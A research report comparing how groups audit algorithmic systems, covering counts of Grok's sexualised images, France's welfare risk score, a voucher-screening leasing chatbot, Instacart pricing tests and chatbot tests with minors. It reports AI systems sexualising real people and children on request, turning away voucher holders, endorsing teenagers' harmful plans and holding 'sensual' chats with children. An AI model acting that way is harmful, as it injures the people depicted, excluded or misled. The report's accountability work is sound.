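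None of this undermines the finding that Grok posted millions of sexualised images. The definition of "sexualised" matters more. CCDH's category covers anyone in swimwear, so it would include an ordinary beach picture as well as CCDH's examples of transparent bikinis and sexual fluids. Readers who think "3 million sexualised images" refers only to images like CCDH's examples will overestimate how many images were that explicit.

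CCDH has also overstated how much it reviewed manually. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a spokesperson saying the estimates came from "a manually reviewed, representative sample", but CCDH's report describes manual review only for the images of children.

### The 101 images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.5%, and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Chance affects this estimate much more because the count is so small. A count of 101 is compatible with a true average of 82 to 123 in samples of this size, which scales up to about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

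False alarms could distort the estimate more than that, because a small error rate has a larger effect on the count when the harm is rare. Almost all of the 20,000 images were not sexualised images of children, so a classifier that wrongly flagged just 0.25% of them would produce about 50 false flags. Removing those would halve the 101 and bring the estimate below 12,000. The same error rate would hardly affect the estimate of 3 million, because it would add fewer than 20 images to a count of 12,995.

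Fontana and colleagues used an open-source AI model, Qwen3.5, to screen about 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image. The model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526. The model had wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the harmless conversations, but because these were far more common than harmful ones, 42% of its flags were wrong. Without the manual check, the estimated prevalence would have been 5.3% instead of 3%.

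CCDH also had people check the images of children to confirm that the person was "clearly under the age of 18". This removes most of the concern about false positives. Reviewers can misjudge age, especially when the face is partly or wholly invented, but requiring a clear case should exclude most teenagers whose age is in doubt. The count of 101 is therefore much more reliable than a raw classifier count would be.

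Manual review of the flagged images can't find images that the software missed. CCDH also took necessary steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material. If those steps excluded the worst images, its count is too low. If the process missed a fifth of the images it should have caught, the corrected estimate would be about 29,000, just above the top of the range that accounts for chance alone.

Missed cases are hard to measure when the harm is rare. In the Delft study, three people checked 100 conversations that a model had flagged and 100 that it had not, and Fontana and colleagues concluded that the model probably missed few cases. Their 98.3% recall for Grok's compliance is consistent with one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. But the model left about 47,400 conversations unflagged. If it missed one in a hundred of those, it missed about 470 cases, enough to raise the prevalence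 from 3% to 4%. One miss is too few to establish the rate, so the true number could be far lower or far higher.

A larger check helps less than one might expect. If CCDH had examined 1,000 of its 19,899 other images and found no missed images of children, the full sample could still contain up to 60, at 95% confidence. Setting the software to flag anything doubtful and having people review every flag is more practical, but reviewers then have to look at many disturbing images. Fontana and colleagues used only one annotator for that stage, to limit how many people saw the images. In the smaller check, their three annotators had disagreed over whether some images showed a real person or were intimate.

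For AI Forensics, Bouchaud reported that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. A manual check found that 30 of these images showed girls or young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. CCDH used a broader definition of "sexualised", included boys, and covered the peak of the surge, and any of these could have contributed.

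Small changes in wording have since made these figures sound more certain or worse. The policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) changed "18 years old or younger" to "under 18", though it added a footnote saying that the people were not necessarily in minimal attire. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites CCDH for "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of CCDH's estimate, and a picture of a child in a swimsuit can meet CCDH's definition without meeting the legal one.

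Musk's denial covered a narrower category of images than CCDH's count. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reported that he said he was not aware that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images". His statement could be true even if CCDH classified all 101 images correctly, because a child in a bikini isn't naked.

### Consent, originals and private images

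None of the three counts measured consent. CCDH says it had neither the prompts nor the original pictures, so it couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph of a real woman or entirely generated, or whether the original was already sexualised. If a professional model asked Grok to edit her own photograph to show her in a bikini, the result would count the same as an image of a woman whom someone else had digitally undressed without her consent.

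Other accounts soon dropped that caveat. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The Times, which hadn't measured consent either, wrote of a "burst of nonconsensual images".

There is good evidence that many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies, nearly always to somebody else's post. Those posts included questions and every other kind of request, so the 95% figure does not show what share of the images were non-consensual. In most of the examples involving minors where Bouchaud describes the requests, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users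 then asked Grok to sexualise them.

Fontana and colleagues came closer to establishing whether the person pictured had consented, because they had the users' requests. In 1,469 of their 1,526 confirmed cases, the user said the picture showed someone else, and in the other 57 the user claimed to be the person pictured. They treat this as only a rough guide, since a user may have a friend's permission or may lie about who is in the photograph.

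The number of images also doesn't measure how many victims there were or how many people made requests. A user can make dozens of images from one photograph. In the Delft sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

The largest gap in a count of public posts is private use of Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok in January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than most of what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics doesn't describe the conversations as a random sample, so they can't show how common such images were in private use. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation also found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

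AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which is good evidence that X's restrictions had an effect there. The Delft study's 3% can't be used to extend this trend because it covers only explicit requests for intimate images of real people, a share that would have been well below 50% even at the peak.

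### Figures from xAI and regulators

xAI could test all of these estimates from its own logs. It didn't respond to the Times in January, and neither xAI nor X appears to have published a count by early December 2026.

Regulators haven't supplied a count either, although some coverage gives the impression that Canada's did. In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law, but it attributed the figure of "millions" of deepfakes to news organisations. According to Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, the investigation also cites the figure of 1.8 million and CCDH's estimates.

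The insauga article *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reported that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, credited "researchers" with the finding that Grok had at one point made well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour. Global News' *Grok AI broke Canada’s laws, created 6K sexual deepfakes per hour* presented the number as the commissioner's own finding. Either way, it doesn't confirm CCDH's estimate of 3 million images in 11 days, which averages about 11,400 an hour.

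Ofcom, the British regulator, is better placed to check. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that the regulator has used its formal powers to gather "an extensive amount of information" in its inquiry into X. As of 14 October, Ofcom had published no image counts and reached no provisional decision. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. Either regulator could ask for a random sample of Grok's images from those weeks, with the prompts and original photographs, which would show how many people were sexualised at someone else's request.

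## Investigating systems outsiders cannot query

Investigators could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. There is no such public record of a welfare agency's fraud scores, a landlord's tenant-screening results, police face searches or prices set for individual shoppers. Usually only the operator can enter data into these systems. The people affected see a result without the reason for it, or never learn that software was involved. Civil society groups have studied such systems in four ways: obtaining the code, sending in matched enquirers, asking volunteers to compare what each of them sees, and interviewing people hurt by a decision.

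### The French benefits score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the family branch of the French welfare system, gives each benefit recipient a risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. Every month it analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a post by La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights organisation that has led the campaign against the score.

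French law lets people request a public body's source code as an administrative document, with some exceptions. The group used this right to obtain two versions of the code that CNAF had used between 2010 and 2018, and published its analysis in November 2023. CNAF withheld the version then in use, arguing that claimants could use it to avoid checks.

The old code used logistic regression, a standard way of turning a list of facts into a probability. Each characteristic of a household has a weight. The program adds up the weights that apply to get a total, *z*, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which lies between 0 and 1. An investigator who has the weights doesn't need access to the agency's computers. She can invent two households that differ in one respect, calculate both scores and compare them. This is a form of paired testing that needs no human testers, and chance doesn't affect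 the result because the same facts always give the same score.

The effect of one characteristic on the score depends on the household's other characteristics. A weight of 1 raises the score from 0.12 to 0.27 for a household with a total of −2, but from 0.50 to 0.73 for a household with a total of 0. A report that gives a single figure for how much unemployment adds to the score should therefore state which household the figure applies to.

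According to La Quadrature du Net, low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits all raise the score. The group had the code, so it did not have to infer this from a pattern of checks.

The code doesn't show that the extra checks were mistaken. Benefits that depend on income are easy to get wrong because claimants have to report every change, so a score that accurately predicted overpayments might still rank poor households high. To test its accuracy, an outsider would need the results of checks on randomly chosen households. Even an accurate score may be unlawful if, for example, the agency can't justify its effect on disabled people, but a court would have to decide that.

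Other documents help establish what the agency knew. La Quadrature du Net obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by the group's account, recognised the score's discriminatory effects. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, told the court that the discrimination was serious. In minutes apparently from November 2025, a working group of CNAF's ethics committee noted a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe. It added that a court might treat the score as an automated decision if the score determined the outcome in practice, even with a person involved. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The study and the minutes are good evidence of what CNAF had heard by 2025, but not of what it knew when it introduced the score fifteen years earlier.

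The usual weakness of this method is that the code is outdated. A records request can take years, and the agency can then reply, perhaps evasively but correctly, that it no longer uses the model the group analysed. Minutes from CNAF's ethics committee, apparently from October 2025, describe tests of a 17-variable model that did not account for a reform under which the state fills in part of claimants' quarterly income declarations. The reform should prevent some of the reporting mistakes the score is meant to find, so even the newer model was partly out of date before testing finished.

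Old weights can overstate or understate a system's current harm, because the agency may have since dropped a variable that critics attacked or added one with the same effect. Zaccour and colleagues warn that auditors can miss significant disparities when their data don't match the structure that the deployed system uses. A group that relies on old code should give the dates of each version beside every finding and send a new request whenever the agency changes the model.

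CNAF published the code of its current model on 15 January 2026. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended keeping that code secret, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. Publication mostly solves the problem of outdated code until the next version, and it weakens the argument that secrecy was necessary.

The case is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Fifteen organisations had asked CNAF to withdraw the score, and the agency did not answer by the deadline, which counts as a refusal in French law. The English text of their application dates the refusal to 16 September 2024 (Amnesty International, 2024). They challenged it the following month on grounds of data protection and discrimination. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling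 would apply across Europe. When the coalition filed its observations in February 2026, it was still waiting for a public hearing, which it expected that spring.

### Matched testers and a leasing assistant

Tenant-screening software is as hard for outsiders to query as a benefits-scoring system, but they may be able to query the system used in the step before it. Some large American landlords use a chatbot to answer first enquiries, and anyone looking for a flat can write to it.

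Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman from the Chicago area, uses a housing choice voucher, a federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes. After Harbor Group Management rejected her application for a flat in the suburb of Wheeling, she went to Open Communities, a local fair housing group. The group investigated for more than six months and then sued with her in September 2023, according to The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023). The suit alleged that Harbor and its technology supplier had used a chatbot posing as a leasing assistant to detect voucher holders and tell them about what Open Communities called an "automatic blanket ban".

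In a matched test of such a chatbot, two testers ask about the same flat and only one mentions a voucher. This is easier than testing human landlords because the testers can send otherwise identical messages a few minutes apart. The informative pairs are those in which the testers get different answers. If the voucher made no difference, each tester would be equally likely to be the one refused in such a pair, and the probability that the voucher holder would be refused in all of eight such pairs would be 1 in 256.

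An explicit refusal is easier to prove than subtler discrimination. If a chatbot writes that the landlord doesn't take vouchers, the reason is in the message, so a saved copy is enough without a second tester. Investigators need matched pairs of testers for subtler discrimination, such as when voucher holders wait longer for a reply, get fewer viewing times or are told that nothing is available.

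The usual weakness of these paired tests is imperfect matching. The two testers may give different moving dates or have telephone numbers from different areas. A voucher also changes the tenant's own share of the rent, so a landlord can say that the chatbot was responding to her finances. To measure how much the chatbot's answers vary by chance, investigators can also send pairs in which neither tester mentions a voucher. If those pairs get different answers as often as the others, the voucher probably isn't the cause.

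Even perfectly matched enquiries can test only the first conversation. The screening software used after that requires a real name and credit record, and a tester who invents them on a formal application could be committing fraud.

The claim of racial discrimination also needed demographic evidence. The federal Fair Housing Act bans discrimination by race but doesn't mention vouchers, so the plaintiffs argued that refusing vouchers disproportionately affected African American applicants. Testers can prove that a chatbot refuses vouchers, but only figures on who holds vouchers in the area can show which racial group this affects most.

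The parties had settled by January 2024, according to Law360's *Open Communities et al v. Harbor Group Management Co., LLC et al* (2023), so no court decided whether the chatbot had broken the law. Harbor agreed not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income, to review its policies with Open Communities and to accept two years of monitoring. Open Communities reported that Harbor also agreed to fair housing training for employees nationwide. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* adds that Harbor had to report voucher applications and denials in eight states, including California and Virginia. PERQ, the software supplier, agreed to limit the replies its leasing assistants give for any of its clients.

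The promise made by PERQ, the chatbot's supplier, may matter more than the one made by Harbor, the landlord, because it also affects landlords whom nobody had tested. If Open Communities had pursued only Harbor, PERQ could have kept selling the same chatbot to others. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, advises campaigners to map a system's supply chain early.

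The monitoring gave Open Communities figures on real applicants that no tester could have collected. But counts of applications and denials leave out anyone the chatbot turned away in the first conversation, where the alleged harm occurred, because those people never applied. A better agreement would also require the landlord to keep the chatbot's conversations and hand over a random sample.

### Instacart's prices

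Customers on a shopping app see only their own prices. To find out whether Instacart, the largest online grocery marketplace in North America, showed different people different prices, investigators had to compare prices across many customers' accounts at the same time.

Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union tested prices at Safeway and Target stores in September 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each on one store. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, and researchers guided them through adding the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets. The volunteers sent in screenshots and did not buy anything. Where possible, they chose store collection so that delivery would not affect the prices. 437 people took part, and the researchers analysed 193 submissions.

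Grocery prices change, so if the volunteers had checked on different days, a sale or a routine update could explain any difference in the prices they saw. Because they checked the same products at the same store at the same time, either Instacart treated the accounts differently or something went wrong in the test. The fifth test, in which 14 people sat in one room in Washington, D.C., gave similar results, so the shoppers' locations are an unlikely cause.

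About 74% of the products had more than one price. Among those, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

The best evidence that the price differences were deliberate is that shoppers fell into groups whose members saw identical prices for every product in the basket. In Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven such groups. Volunteers' mistakes or slow updates would have produced scattered differences instead.

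Whole baskets differed less than single products, because a shopper who saw a high price for one item often saw a low price for another. The study quotes these totals:

| Store | Lowest basket | Highest basket | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
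| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

The study estimates that price variation could cost a family about $1,200 a year, which is the average variation of about 7% multiplied by an annual grocery bill of $17,424. That figure is too high for a typical family, as the table shows. The 7% is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest totals shoppers saw, so a family would pay $1,200 more only if it always got the highest prices and was compared with one that always got the lowest. In North Canton, where the study gives most of the distribution, the average shopper saw a total about 2% above the lowest, or about $350 a year on the same grocery bill.

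Even the $350 figure is based on the assumption that everybody would have got the lowest price without the experiments. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see a "standard price". At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest. Instacart may have overcharged 92% of them, or $4.89 may have been the standard price and the rest got a discount. Checking the shelf price that day would have helped to settle this, but the study did not cover in-store prices.

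*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a later slide presentation by staff of two of the groups, lists "92% of shoppers paid MORE than lowest price" among the main findings without giving the figure's context. The 92% comes from the Seattle store. The share in Saint Paul was about three quarters, and no volunteer in any of the tests paid anything.

The volunteers were not typical shoppers, which is the usual weakness of this method. Many were Consumer Reports members who had helped with earlier research, and all could use a shopping app and take screenshots during a video call. The investigators removed more than half of the submissions, mostly because they were incomplete or showed the wrong product, size or store. Removing them was right, since a larger box of cereal would have looked like the same product at a higher price.

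None of this casts much doubt on the finding that prices differed. The effect on the percentages depends on how Instacart assigned prices. If it assigned them at random, as it says, even an unusual group of volunteers would see a fair sample of the prices. If it used personal data, Consumer Reports members might see quite different prices from other customers.

The researchers looked for signs of personal pricing and found none. They compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, for the Target tests, previous use of Instacart, and the differences were small and not statistically meaningful. This is moderately good evidence for Instacart's denial. If baskets everywhere varied about as much as in North Canton, a comparison between two halves of the 193 shoppers would usually detect a difference of around 1%. It could easily miss a difference that affected only a small group or depended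 on something the survey didn't ask about. Some volunteers opened accounts just for the test, so Instacart had no purchase history to base their prices on.

In their slides, Gardner and Gedye cite Instacart patents that mention income, age and purchase history. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. The patents show that someone had thought of using personal data to set prices, but they aren't evidence that Instacart did so in September 2025.

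Instacart's other answers were less convincing. It said that retailers set and control their own prices on the app, and that only ten of them ran such tests. Target then said that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing the size of that charge. Instacart itself was therefore running the experiment at two of the five stores.

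The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. Thirteen days later Instacart ended all tests of item prices, but maintained that the tests had never used personal data or individual shopping behaviour. It still lets retailers and brands test different promotions on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. One practice the study found, showing shoppers the same sale price beside different "original" prices, could therefore continue. For example, one box of crackers cost everyone $3.99 but was shown as reduced from $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

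Authorities responded quickly, and mostly to the possibility of personal pricing, which the study had not found. In January 2026 New York's attorney general demanded information under a state law on disclosing the use of personal data in pricing, Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026) reported. In March the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Instacart for documents. His letter was about "surveillance pricing", meaning prices based on a profile of the individual customer, and cited the 23% gap in support. (A $60 million settlement between Instacart and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came nine days after the study but concerned delivery fees and subscriptions.)

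On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that the orders cover the inputs and tools each company uses and give it 45 days to reply. Screenshots could show that prices differed, but the companies' own records are the best way to find out why.

### Interviews and case files

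A group that cannot get a system's code or compare its results can still find people the system has refused and ask them what happened.

For *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch investigated Takaful, a cash assistance programme in Jordan that the World Bank has helped to finance. An algorithm uses 57 indicators of a family's circumstances to rank applicants by how poor they appear to be, and the programme pays those ranked poorest. The researchers interviewed dozens of people, including applicants who described going without necessities after the programme rejected them. Some said that owning a car had counted against them, though they needed it to fetch water or get to work.

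Good interviewers check a family's account by asking for the refusal notice, rent receipts, utility bills and medical records, comparing the dates, and speaking separately to relatives or social workers. The case file can then prove that the family was poor, that it applied and that the programme refused it, which is direct evidence that particular people were harmed.

It is harder to prove which part of an algorithm caused a refusal when the weights are hidden. A family refused by Jordan's Takaful programme may be right to blame its car, but another indicator may have mattered more. The cause is much clearer when the rule is known. Takaful pays larger households more but counts only members who are Jordanian citizens. Jordanian women can't pass their nationality to their children, so a woman married to a foreigner gets less than a neighbour whose household is the same size but all Jordanian.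 One such household's papers are enough to trace the loss to the rule.

Interviews can't show how common a harm is, because the witnesses are self-selected. Suppose that researchers look for people with complaints about a benefits programme, interview 60 refused applicants, and find that 50 were poor enough to qualify. The programme might still be wrongly refusing 1% of eligible families or 40%. Interviewing 600 people found in the same way would not narrow that range. The selection can also understate the problem, because the people worst affected may have no telephone, may fear losing other benefits if they speak, or may not know that an algorithm ranked them.

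A random sample of applicants would solve most of this, but the agency holds the list. If the agency refuses to share it, investigators can survey households in a few districts, asking everyone about their income and whether they applied, to estimate roughly how often the algorithm excludes poor people. The survey needs to include families who receive the money, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the algorithm excludes more poor people than caseworkers would.

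That comparison matters to Human Rights Watch's recommendation to move away from narrow targeting towards universal support. The interviews are good evidence that targeting hurts families it wrongly excludes, but they don't show whether those families would be better off if the same budget were spread over everyone in smaller payments.

Case files also benefit from a second search by someone who did not compile them. When Pi and colleagues had other researchers review their 43 case records, the reviewers disagreed over 12, mainly because they found news reports, regulatory decisions or court papers that the first researcher had missed. A rights group can do the same before it publishes, checking especially for appeals, because an applicant who was refused may have since won, and the agency will certainly point that out.

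## How academic, journalistic and regulator-led audits compare

Academics, journalists and regulators use many of the same methods as civil society groups. Any of them can open a chatbot account, survey poor households or ask a public body for its source code. They differ more in what other information they can get, who can influence them and what they can make a company do.

| | Civil society groups | Academics | Journalists | Regulators |
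|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Accounts, public posts, records requests, people affected | The same, plus some platform data and company partnerships | The same as civil society groups, plus confidential sources | Can demand internal records |
| Independence | Usually free of the company, but not of donors or their own campaign | Varies, since some study their employers' or funders' products | Free of the company, but need a story | Free of the company, but subject to politics and lobbying |
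| Speed | Weeks to months | Months to years | Days to months | Months to years |
| Rigour | Varies widely, with little outside review | Peer review, though samples can be tiny | Editors and lawyers check facts, while statistics vary | Formal procedures, but often relies on companies' own answers |
| Openness of data | Often prompts and examples, seldom every transcript | Often full methods and results | Some documents, but sources stay secret | Mostly summaries |
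| Legal power | None, but can sue | None | None | Orders and fines |
| Usual consequences | Press coverage, lawsuits, some moratoriums | Often unclear | Official inquiries, lawsuits, product changes | Penalties and new standards |

There are many exceptions. For instance, CCDH's count of Grok's images came out as quickly as The New York Times's, and some technical non-profits may qualify for vetted access to platform data.

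### Who investigates and what follows

The row on consequences largely follows *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which compares 341 academic audit papers from 2018 to 2022 with the work of journalists, civil society groups, government bodies, law firms, consultancies and companies that publish reports on themselves.

Academics mostly measured systems and left others to demand changes. About a third of the papers on particular products, models or algorithms mentioned bias in the abstract, but only 14% mentioned accountability. Many of the prominent papers had co-authors at large technology companies, who were usually studying their own company's systems. Civil society groups paid more attention to surveillance technology than anyone else and used the widest range of methods, including forensic analysis of phones. Britain's data protection regulator mainly checked whether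 organisations followed the required procedures.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. In one of their examples, reporting helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. They also credited civil society groups with significant results, often in court. The ACLU, for instance, won an injunction in Idaho against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities.

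This comparison is unfair to academics. The academic sample includes every paper at the chosen conferences that met the criteria, however obscure. The journalism sample includes only ProPublica and The Markup, which Birhane and colleagues picked because they were prominent, and outlets become prominent partly because their investigations have consequences. The survey is good evidence that journalism can change a system, but weak evidence that it does so more often than research. It also left out economics and sociology journals, which publish many paired tests for discrimination.

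In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) counted investigations by starting with the harms. They studied 1,060 incidents from a public, volunteer-maintained repository of AI harms and found formal investigations in 357. Regulators and government bodies led investigations in 220 incidents, the media in 77 and AI companies in 72. Some incidents had more than one investigator. Advocacy groups investigated about 1% of all 1,060 incidents, or roughly 11, and academics investigated about six.

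These figures probably understate how much civil society investigations matter. The study counted responses to incidents, but people often first learn of a harm from a civil society test. The ACLU's test of Rekognition, for example, would more naturally count as an incident than as a response to one. The repository also relies mainly on news reports, which are more likely to cover a government inquiry than a small group's test.

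Coding errors could also change the smaller figures. A language model did most of the coding, and in a check against human coders it correctly identified who had acted in only 79% of cases. If it made errors at that rate among the 357 investigations, about 75 would have the wrong investigator, nearly seven times the number attributed to advocacy groups. Errors on that scale would still leave regulators in the lead, but they could change the ranking of advocacy groups and academics.

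The penalty figures are more convincing because they match what the law allows. Regulators and government bodies imposed the penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to one. Advocacy groups started lawsuits in 44 incidents, compared with about five for the media and none for academics.

### Chatbots and minors

Investigations are easier to compare when they cover the same subject, and in 2025 an academic, a news agency and two regulators all examined how chatbots treat minors, as CCDH did in *Fake Friend*.

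*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, companion apps and apps that offer therapy. Clark, who works at Boston University's medical school, posed as three troubled teenagers, who each asked the chatbots to support two bad ideas, such as bringing a knife to school or going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. Clark pressed each chatbot for a clear answer and counted only explicit support. The chatbots supported the ideas in 19 of 60 cases (32%), and none opposed all six.

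Nine of the 19 cases of support were for one idea, a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month without talking to any human. Without it, the rate would be about 20%. None of the chatbots supported a boy's plan to try cocaine. Like CCDH's 53%, the headline figure depends heavily on the mix of requests.

This peer-reviewed study was no more rigorous than the best advocacy tests. Clark chose the chatbots by convenience, played all three teenagers and scored the replies himself. CCDH, by contrast, repeated its prompts and had a second researcher check the coding. Both of Clark's tables add up to 20 endorsements, but the text gives 19. The reviewers missed this minor error, and readers can find it only because Clark published a result for every chatbot.

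The article presents its result more carefully than most advocacy reports do. Clark calls it a small pilot study and lists its weaknesses, including the short conversations and artificial scenarios. His clinical knowledge also helped him recognize, for example, that several chatbots had ignored clear signs of mania in a boy who wanted to leave school. But an advocacy group could have found the same thing by hiring a clinician, as the Youth AI Safety Institute later did. Clark also takes positions on policy, recommending certification, parental consent and legal liability for companies.

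Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described Meta's internal chatbot standards, a document of more than 200 pages that a reporter obtained and that no persona test could have uncovered. The standards allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the reporter, Horwitz, the document recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

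A tester who gets a flirtatious reply on a child's account can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the company permitted the reply. The document showed that Meta's written rules permitted such replies. This is strong evidence that the company knew, which is hard for outsiders to prove. But the document doesn't show how often the chatbots flirted with children, and according to the standards, the replies they described were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Other reporters had already found that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

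Nobody can count on getting such a document, and following up on one is hard. Meta refused to give Horwitz the revised version, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the deleted passages.

Regulators can demand internal information and ask for it again later. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test their chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders also asked how common sexually themed conversations with minors were, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*. The companies have the logs needed to measure this.

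The public has learned little from these orders so far. The FTC issued them under a power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published any findings. (It has also been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.)

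Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, was much faster. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to four companies that offer AI companions, and it published a summary of their answers in March 2026. eSafety says companies that ignore such notices can face civil penalties. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that none of the four had robust age checks between July and September 2025. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected messages about self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

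A persona test could have revealed the missing referrals and weak age checks, but not the missing staff. But eSafety's findings rest on what the companies reported about themselves, and a company may truthfully say it has a filter without knowing how often the filter fails.

The figures on user complaints are particularly easy to misread, because a company can look safe if it makes complaining difficult. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and Nomi confirmed two. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children, about 17 times as many had used Character.AI as Nomi, yet Character.AI had more than 700 times as many confirmed reports. The comparison is rough, because the reports came from users of all ages around the world. Character.AI might have the bigger problem, or its users might find it easier to complain.

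Nomi's chatbot supported five of the six bad ideas in Clark's study, more than any other chatbot he tested, and eSafety later found that the company had no safety staff. That finding makes Clark's result, which comes from three conversations with one researcher, harder to dismiss as chance, though it doesn't prove that better staffing would have changed the replies.

eSafety's notices also had consequences. Chub AI withdrew from Australia when the regulator contacted it, and Character.AI later removed the chat function from its service for under-18s, eSafety reports. The notice was probably not Character.AI's only reason. The company was also facing a lawsuit in the United States from a mother whose son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its chatbots.

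Civil society tests recorded what a chatbot actually wrote to an apparent child, such as the suicide plan in *Fake Friend*. Meta's rules and the companies' answers could not provide such a record. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative also spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's characters, while Clark's conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes each. The extra time gave the two groups a better chance of seeing a relationship develop.

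### Deep access to Amsterdam's welfare model

Outsiders occasionally get the kind of access that regulators have. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published the results in June 2025. The city gave the reporters details of how the model worked and results from its use on real applicants.

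An early version of the city's model wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, so its developers reweighted the training data to reduce this bias. In 2023 the city tried the revised model on about 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

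An investigator with only the code, as La Quadrature du Net had for the French benefits score, would probably have missed this. The Amsterdam reporters could compare the model's predictions with what happened. They could also show that a fairness correction which worked in development had failed in use, which matters to any city considering a similar model.

Governments rarely grant such access, and those that do are probably not typical. Amsterdam had already dropped Smart Check when the investigation appeared, so it had less to lose than an agency still defending its system in court. The investigation is strong evidence about one model and a useful warning about others, but it can't show how most welfare algorithms perform.

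### New York's compulsory hiring audits

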